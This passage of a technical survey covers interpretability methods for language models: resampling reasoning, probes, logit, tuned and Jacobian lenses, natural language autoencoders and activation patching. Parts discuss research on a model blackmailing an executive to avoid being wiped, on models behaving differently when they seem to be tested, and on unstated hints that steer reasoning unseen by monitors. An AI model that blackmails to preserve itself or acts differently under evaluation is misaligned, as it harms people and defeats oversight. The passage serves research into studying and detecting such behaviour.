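Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes/no outcome near 50 per cent. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also made almost no difference. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect. The simpler counterfactual importance had differed little between categories, presumably because the models kept regenerating what the researchers removed.

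The higher score for planning is hard to interpret, however, because counterfactual++ importance selects continuations by their content. If a continuation never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle, the model has probably already dropped the idea of blackmail, so a different outcome is almost guaranteed. This selection could inflate the score for planning, but it doesn't readily explain why the score for self-preservation is so low.

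The low score shows that the written statements matter little, but it doesn't rule out that the models have a drive to preserve themselves. The prompt still contains the planned wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation implies for Alex's ability to pursue its goals. A motive that arises from these could influence the decision even if the model doesn't write it down. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and acknowledge that a model's internal representations may differ from its written reasoning.

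A model's behaviour can persist after the stated reasoning that seems to explain it is removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until they could no longer detect any mention of being tested. The main model, a Nemotron, still used type hints more often in test-like tasks, with a gap of 7.0 per cent. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3 per cent.

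Evidence is mixed on whether remarks about being tested affect the behaviour of models without such training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that the remarks had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks, while Aranguri and Bloom found that they made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on the FORTRESS benchmark.

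### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also tested whether an inserted sentence could turn a model away from blackmail. They chose the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance and inserted sentences that, for example, expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. They wrote the off-policy sentences themselves or took them from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the model generated candidates at each position, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

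The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, cutting the rate by up to 100 per cent for some targets. The results were similar in a second scenario, about whistleblowing.

The models' immediate reactions differed much less. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan right after 64.7 per cent of the handwritten sentences and 67.4 per cent of the resampled ones. This suggests that models often changed course after a handwritten sentence but later returned to their original plan. In the slides for a talk on *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) propose that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. Von Recum and colleagues saw similar recoveries from altered steps in mathematics.

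A model may be more likely to write "But is that ethical?" when its reasoning is already moving away from blackmail. Choosing that sentence could then select a trajectory that would have ended differently even without it. Macar and colleagues do not address this possible objection.

This objection is partly wrong, because a sentence at a given position has the same effect whether the model sampled it or a person typed it. The selection also depends only on the inserted sentence, whereas counterfactual++ importance selects on everything that follows.

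The groups still differ in where the expression of doubt can appear, which could affect the results. A handwritten one can go anywhere, but resampling produces one only where the model sometimes writes it, and the decision may be easiest to change in those places. Repeating the experiment at random positions gave similar results, but the problem remains because the model still had to produce a suitable sentence at those positions.

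Handwritten and resampled sentences also differ in content. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A resampled one was "However, that's speculative", which followed an idea about getting Kyle's passcode from the woman he was seeing. The resampled sentence may work better because it objects to a particular plan. Macar and colleagues partly tested this by letting an agent write sentences while it could see the model's token probabilities, and those sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. A more direct test would be to paraphrase each resampled sentence and insert the paraphrase at the same position.

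The advantage of resampling doesn't hold everywhere. Macar and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, 32.3 per cent of resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9.2 per cent of handwritten ones.

Handwritten text can also change a final answer greatly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included one particular item in each list, in this case Einstein. The researchers then added an instruction to the reasoning to leave that item out, along with a reason. Depending on the model and the reason, the share of lists with the expected item fell from over 99 per cent to between 7 and 44 per cent. Nothing in the question contradicts these instructions, which are much like those in the Thinking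 Intervention experiments, whereas "But is that ethical?" only raises a question that a model can answer before carrying on as before.

How much a step affects the answer also depends on the difficulty of the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes tests that altered one step, deleted the rest and had the model continue. Changes to the wording of school mathematics problems carried through to the answer in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 64.5 per cent for changes to the numbers in harder arithmetic. Task difficulty accounted for nearly all of the variation that the statistical analysis could explain, and the type of change for less than 1 per cent.

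### Reasoning written under a hint

Resampling can also track an influence that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they picked a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

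They then placed the first sentence of the trace in the model's reasoning for the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. This transplant resampling is similar to activation patching, but it transplants text instead of internal values. Since the new prompt contains no hint, any increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer must come from the transplanted text.

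The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplant grew longer, with no jump at a single sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. Someone who checks the reasoning for a single false statement could therefore miss the influence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint. This may help biased steps survive, because von Recum and colleagues found that recovery usually starts with an expression of doubt.

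However, the gradual rise alone does not prove that the hint influenced the reasoning throughout. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and the final answer generally becomes more likely as any trace nears its end. To separate the two effects, they would need to transplant traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint and compare the curves.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) acknowledge that their experiment lacks such a control. They repeated the procedure on the same model with 40 medical traces that never mention the misleading cue. Half of the prompts contained a fabricated clinical claim, and the other half only asserted that a wrong option was correct. With the fabricated claims, the transplanted text made the wrong answer at least 50 per cent likely about a third of the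 way through the median trace. With the bare assertions, this happened about 72 per cent of the way through. The late rise with assertions could be the model committing to an answer near the end, as it ordinarily would, but that explains the early rise less well. Unlike a bare assertion, a fabricated claim gives the model material to reason from.

### Measuring the direction of an effect

KL divergence shows how much a sentence changes the outcome, but not in which direction. It can also rise because of shifts among answers that nobody is interested in. Du and colleagues propose using advantage instead, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

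A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the probability of a chosen outcome given the text s, and Q is the probability of that outcome after adding sentence a. In the refund example, the sentence about the receipt lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.20, so its advantage is −0.30.

Advantage also needs no filter for similar sentences. Du and colleagues point out that counterfactual importance becomes noisy when the model nearly always writes the same thing, because few different continuations remain for comparison. However, a step that the answer logically requires gets an advantage of zero if the model would have reached the answer from any earlier point, so a low advantage doesn't mean that the model didn't use the step.

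Macar and colleagues had used a signed difference in a study of hiring decisions. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, varying only the name on each of eight résumés. To save computation, they generated 500 traces per résumé and name, resampled once from each sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, sentences about the candidate being bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. The model almost never mentions ethnicity or gender in its reasoning, but the names changed how often it wrote sentences that helped or hurt a candidate. On average, these sentences statistically accounted for 77.5 percent of the difference in interview decisions between Black female and white male names. The analysis was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

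Du and colleagues also tested hints, but left them in the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 personal stories in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, and the hint favoured the author. Without the hint, 58 per cent of the traces contained at least one sentence that lastingly changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. With the hint, 15 per cent did. This is compatible with the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found, because the experiments measure different things. In the example that Du and colleagues plot, the hint made the answer almost certain before the reasoning began, so later sentences could add little. Transplanting removes the hint and measures how much of its effect the reasoning text can reproduce. A hint can settle an answer and also influence the reasoning enough to lead an unhinted model to the same answer.

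## Translating activations into words

A hint that never appears in a model's reasoning still has to pass through its activations to affect the answer. But nobody can interpret an activation by looking at its numbers. A readout converts an activation into something a person can understand, such as a score for one property, a ranking of words or a paragraph of text.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe gives the narrowest answer. Researchers choose a property, collect activations from texts for which they know the correct label, and train a small classifier to predict it. The simplest kind is linear:

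p(label | h) = softmax(A h + b)

Here h is the activation, and training sets the matrix A and the vector b. With two labels, this amounts to finding one direction and measuring how far h lies along it.

A high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. If an activation encodes the current word, a large enough probe can memorise a label for each word and score well on a property the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy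 on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

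A high control score doesn't always discredit a probe, because the random labels depend on the word's identity, which the activation usually contains. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.5 per cent on a similar control task, which made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested it was selective.

A control also has to rule out the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The paper therefore compares these probes with control probes trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is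 perfect) was higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe can answer only the question that someone trained it on. A lens needs no such question, because it ranks every token in the model's vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as Geva and colleagues did with GPT-2:

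logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The method works well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, which represent information in a different format. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the method to Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

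The tuned lens corrects for the difference in format with a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the next token but poor at showing how the model arrives at it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on a prompt for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to think of Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with layers scaled so that the last is 100. In the first third of the layers, A_ℓ had almost no effect, and the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens only because of b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

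### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. On the Mars prompt, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at progressively later layers.

To build it, the researchers measure how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer, at that position and every later one. For a small enough change the relationship is linear. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t records how much each number in the final stream moves for a given movement of each number at layer ℓ. They average this matrix over the positions t, the positions t′ ≥ t and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens:

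J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The readout then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that on average makes the model more likely to output that token.

Averaging matters because the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. For example, strengthening an activation's direction for France mostly makes "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "French" more likely in a question about languages. These effects shrink when averaged over a thousand unrelated texts, while the tendency to say "France" recurs often enough to dominate the average.

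The J-lens also avoids a weakness of fitted maps. When a model processes a basketball player's name, its activations are correlated with everything the later layers will compute from that name, so a map trained to predict the final layer learns those correlations. The J-lens instead uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a tiny change in the activations, and a tiny change is less likely to trigger that later computation.

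Counting later positions also helps, because a model processing "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" long before using the word, and a lens that covers only the next token can miss it. However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the J-lens estimates an average over future outputs, and concludes that it mostly reflects a few concepts over a short horizon.

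The J-lens was tested on six sets of prompts with known but unspoken intermediate steps. It recovered these steps more reliably than the other lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Averaging over only ten prompts was enough for it to beat both alternatives. In the Gemma example, "spiders" appeared at layer 21.

### The J-space and what it leaves out

A vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are many ways to write the same activation as a sum of J-lens vectors. To get a meaningful inventory, the researchers allow only a few vectors with non-negative weights:

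h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where every aᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k of them are above zero

The J-space is the set of points that such a sum can match exactly. The researchers usually set k to 25 or less because, at a typical position in the middle layers, adding more vectors improves the match less than adding random directions does.

In these layers, the J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. This figure does not measure the J-space's share of the dimensions or the information. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging Jacobians favours directions whose influence grows through the layers and stays consistent between contexts. Such directions can explain any share of the variance, so the low figure is a finding about the models tested, not a consequence of the method.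 Swapping J-lens vectors can change a model's answer, so the J-space matters despite its small share of the variance. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts this use in interventions as an advantage over the older lenses. But anyone who monitors a model with the J-lens sees only a small part of each activation, so the model may be representing a concept that is not on the list.

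Some concepts are missing because they have no single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and a model that writes numbers digit by digit has no token for twenty-two. One extension has Claude write short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using them. Each word's vector is the average activation at the end of its passages, after some statistical correction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores whole phrases against an activation and checks that the phrase ranking changes when the researchers substitute a different activation.

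The list also has no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of how the model relates them. The readout is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it is unclear whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. Some lists from the middle layers also make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers have not measured how often. For now, these limits make the J-lens more useful for suggesting what a model might be thinking than for confirming it.

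### Training models to describe activations

Descriptions in full sentences can express relations that a list of words cannot. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models at Anthropic to produce them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbaliser, which turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild h from z alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer it has to rebuild. Training minimises the average squared error:

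L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ], with z drawn from AV(h)

The researchers first trained the verbaliser (AV) and the reconstructor (AR) on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, because without this step the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbaliser more the better the reconstructor could recover the activation from its text. The reconstructor learned from the same texts by ordinary regression. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial model helped keep the texts readable.

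They report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions became more informative during training, as measured by five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that saw the full text would do well on all five, so the tests show that the NLAs improved but not that they are needed. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used a harder test, in which Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the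 model did better with NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than with the text itself. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

### Invented details and other errors

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about the model's thinking is unknown.

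A description can be wrong even when the activation can be reconstructed well from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. In an invented example, a verbaliser describes every activation about the sea as "a letter from a sailor", and the reconstructor learns that this phrase stands for the sea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. But a paraphrase would still mention a sailor, so this test cannot detect the kind of error Šekrst and Geld describe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately.

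The verbaliser could also infer the surrounding text and paraphrase it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this possibility with twelve models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. Verbalisers built for the original models named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. They could not have copied it from the text, but they may have inferred it from the hints. Hewitt and Liang's concern about large probes also applies here, because a verbaliser is a full language model and may infer things from an activation that the original model never inferred.

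Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in their NLAs' descriptions by adding a short final phase of training, in which a language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. Its ability to identify a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer peaked early and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving.

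### Editing a description and writing it back

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also use it to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA description mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended the next line with that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the activation at the line break:

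Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

At a steering strength α of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The reported success rate was roughly half, and some lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan.

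Adding "mouse" to an activation might promote the word without changing any plan. A second experiment is less open to this objection because its edit named no number. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the activation's description and added the resulting vector at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public API.

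### Generating text that activates a direction

An NLA needs a second trained model to score its descriptions. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoid this with a maximally activating example metamodel (MAEM). It takes in a direction v and writes a text x that should produce activations pointing the same way. To check the result, the researchers run the original model on the text and compute

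s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the activation at token t. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The same score serves as the reward in training, so no other model has to judge the text.

The researchers trained a MAEM on Qwen3.6-27B and gave it activations from unfamiliar passages. With the average activation subtracted, its texts scored 0.80, or 0.87 for the best of 64 attempts. The best match in 10 million tokens of web text scored 0.60. The MAEM also helped identify steering vectors, which it had not seen in training. A language model that read eight of its texts picked the right concept from ten options 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.8 per cent for an NLA and 85.3 per cent for the J-lens.

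A high score shows that the text activates the direction, but not which aspect of the text is responsible. The examples may also be too alike to show everything the direction responds to. When a language model described features of a sparse autoencoder from MAEM texts, its descriptions matched only 38 per cent of the new passages that activated each feature, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions based on ordinary web text. For 6.5 per cent of features, none of 64 attempts activated the feature. Failures were common for features related to lists and tables, perhaps because a single direction contains little information about the layout that activates them.

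De Schamphelaere and colleagues also compared the methods on Qwen3.6-27B with two sets of prompts that imply a concept without naming it. The first set contains short passages, and the second contains factual questions with an unstated intermediate step. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the concept appeared in at least one of a method's eight outputs or, for the J-lens, among its top ten tokens.

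| Method | Implied concept | Intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | 48.0 | 81.5 |
| MAEM | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| J-lens, eight layers combined | 15.7 | 41.3 |
| J-lens, one layer | 10.8 | 20.7 |
| Search of web text | 8.8 | 31.5 |

The NLA's texts were about four times as long as the MAEM's, which gave it more chances to include the right word. When a language model judged the outputs instead, with a correction for false matches, the two methods did not differ significantly on implied concepts, but the NLA still did better on intermediate steps. The NLA also takes a lot of compute to run because it generates about 500 tokens of text per activation, while the J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer.

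### What a readout establishes

A successful readout shows that an activation contains information in a form the readout method can extract, but later layers may not use that information. A readout can also fail when the information is present.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues give an example from the blackmail scenario. At a colon in an email's timestamp, the MAEM produced text about surviving imminent deletion, and the J-lens, a quite different method, listed "survival". But the preceding emails discuss the plan to wipe Alex, so the activation may reflect only the model's understanding of the story. The readouts also don't show whether a drive for self-preservation contributes to the blackmail, a question that Macar and colleagues' resampling left open. To find out, researchers would have to change the activation and see whether the model's decision changes.

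## Swapping activations to test what a model uses

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Researchers can also measure how much each patch changes the output. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used activation patching in their experiment with the Colosseum and the Louvre.

### Three runs and a recovery score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the method into three runs of the same model:

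1. Clean run: run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it should complete with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. Patched run: run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

If the patched run shifts towards "Paris", later layers use something in that activation that differs between the two landmarks. Researchers repeat the patch at other layers and positions to map where the model uses this information. They often start with the whole residual stream, then patch smaller parts, such as single neurons or attention heads. Attention heads are the parallel units within an attention step, and each moves its own kind of information between positions.

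To measure the shift, researchers often compare the logits of the two answers. Here, the logit difference (LD) is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The recovery score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch closes three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

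Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to probabilities. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so their effects on the logits roughly add up too. Their effects on probabilities don't, because how much a logit change shifts a probability depends on its starting value. Counting correct answers is cruder still. It would miss the effect of a patch that moved the logit difference from −2 to −0.5, because the model would still favour "Rome", whereas the logit difference would give that patch a score of 0.25.

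The score can also rise when a patch only disrupts the model. If the disruption left both answers equally likely, the logit difference would be 0 and the score 0.33, even though the patch had carried over no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

### Sufficient and necessary activations

Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Noising does the reverse, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the model needs the clean activation to keep its answer.

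The two directions can give different results. Suppose an answer depends on two components, A and B, and a researcher patches only A.

| How the answer depends on A and B | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No change, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| Either is enough | The answer returns | No change, because B is still clean |

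A sufficient activation may also reveal little about how the model reached its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the earlier steps. Researchers can trace those steps with path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component.

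*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, supports both noising and denoising and uses noising by default. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, so each pair already provides a clean and a corrupted input.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, an early form of patching that needs only one prompt, in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts. They added random noise to the vectors that the model looks up for the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", instead of naming another landmark. They then restored clean activations one group at a time. According to Zhang and Nanda, this work located factual recall in early-middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject.

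Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of real prompts, patching five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but the peak was barely visible when they replaced the subject with a similar one. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting a prompt by replacing words with similar ones rather than by adding noise, because the corrupted prompt is then ordinary text that the model can process normally. Noise can disrupt parts of the model unrelated to the fact being tested. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 small normally helps to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" by detecting that "John" appears twice. Under noise, patching made this head appear to hurt performance.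 Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are wrong, and on some arithmetic tasks the replacement prompts gave a sharper peak than noise did.

### Exchanging two concepts within an activation

A patch carries over everything that differs between the two prompts at the chosen position. With the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, that includes the city, but also the country, the building's age and much else. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use a narrower edit that exchanges two concepts and needs no second prompt. It relies on J-lens vectors, each of which makes the model more likely, on average, to say a particular word. For a source word s and a target word t, the edit is:

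V = [v_s v_t]

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V is a matrix with the two J-lens vectors as its columns. Its pseudoinverse, V†, gives how much of each vector to add together to get as close as possible to the activation h. The function σ swaps these two amounts, and the last line applies the change to h.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (3.6, 0.8, 5), with v_s = (1, 0, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Three units of v_s plus one unit of v_t make (3.6, 0.8, 0), so c = (3, 1). Swapping the amounts gives (1, 3), and one unit of v_s plus three units of v_t make (2.8, 2.4, 0). Both vectors have a zero in the third position, so the third number stays the same and h′ = (2.8, 2.4, 5).

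The pseudoinverse matters because the vectors overlap. Taking the dot product of h with each vector separately would give 3.6 and 2.8, which are both too high because each includes part of the other concept.

### Unspoken steps and planned rhymes

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens listed "Soccer", and the model then said "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the "Rugby" vector is built to promote that word.

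Swapping a word that the model never outputs is a better test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider first. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activations changed its answer from 8 to 6. Another test used a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small". Replacing the English words "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" in the activations changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

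In a third experiment, a prompt described a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and stated whether the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model normally repeated A after a happy outcome and switched to B after a sad one. Swapping the J-lens vector for repeating with the one for switching reversed the model's choice in both cases.

A swap can also change words that come before the planned word. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the J-lens already listed "fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". The model seems to have chosen "morning" to suit the planned rhyme. However, "morning" often appears with "light", so the swap might have made it more likely by association,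 without any plan.

The researchers tested how often such swaps work, using 50 factual prompts that each required one unspoken step. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. A swap counted as successful only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps that used vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded less often on all three models.

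### Swapping the answer as a control

A successful swap doesn't prove that the model looked up the number of legs on an ant. The "spider" vector might contain some of the direction for "8", and the "ant" vector some of the direction for "6". The swap would then insert part of the new answer directly.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and varied the layers at which they applied each swap. Swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. Both swaps should take effect at the same depth if the intermediate worked only through a trace of the answer, so this is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. However, the comparison covers only Sonnet 4.5's successful trials, so it doesn't explain why the other 30 per cent failed.

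An arithmetic experiment on Opus 4.5 gives evidence about the order of the steps without using J-lens vectors. To complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model can compute 21, then 42, then 49. To change the first value, the researchers averaged the model's activations over many prompts in which the sum had a different value, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer when they applied it about 71 per cent of the way through the layers. The same kind of edit worked at about 79 per cent for 42 and only in the last few layers for 49. The J-lens had listed each number at about the depth where its edit worked.

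Further swaps on Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the model continues its calculation with whatever number is swapped in. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A swap that merely promoted numbers associated with 63 should have favoured the same answer both times. Replacing the model's representation of "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to rely on parts of the activation that the J-lens vectors don't capture.

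### One swap for several questions

If a model stores "France" in a common format, the same edit should work whatever the question is about. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed from Paris to Beijing, from French to Chinese and from Europe to Asia. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the answer about currency also changed, to the yuan.

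The result shows that different lookups respond to the same direction, as a common format requires. It doesn't rule out the model storing a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. Anthropic argues that with separate copies, the swap would have changed at most one answer. But the researchers made the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, so it could have altered several copies at once if they all used the same direction.

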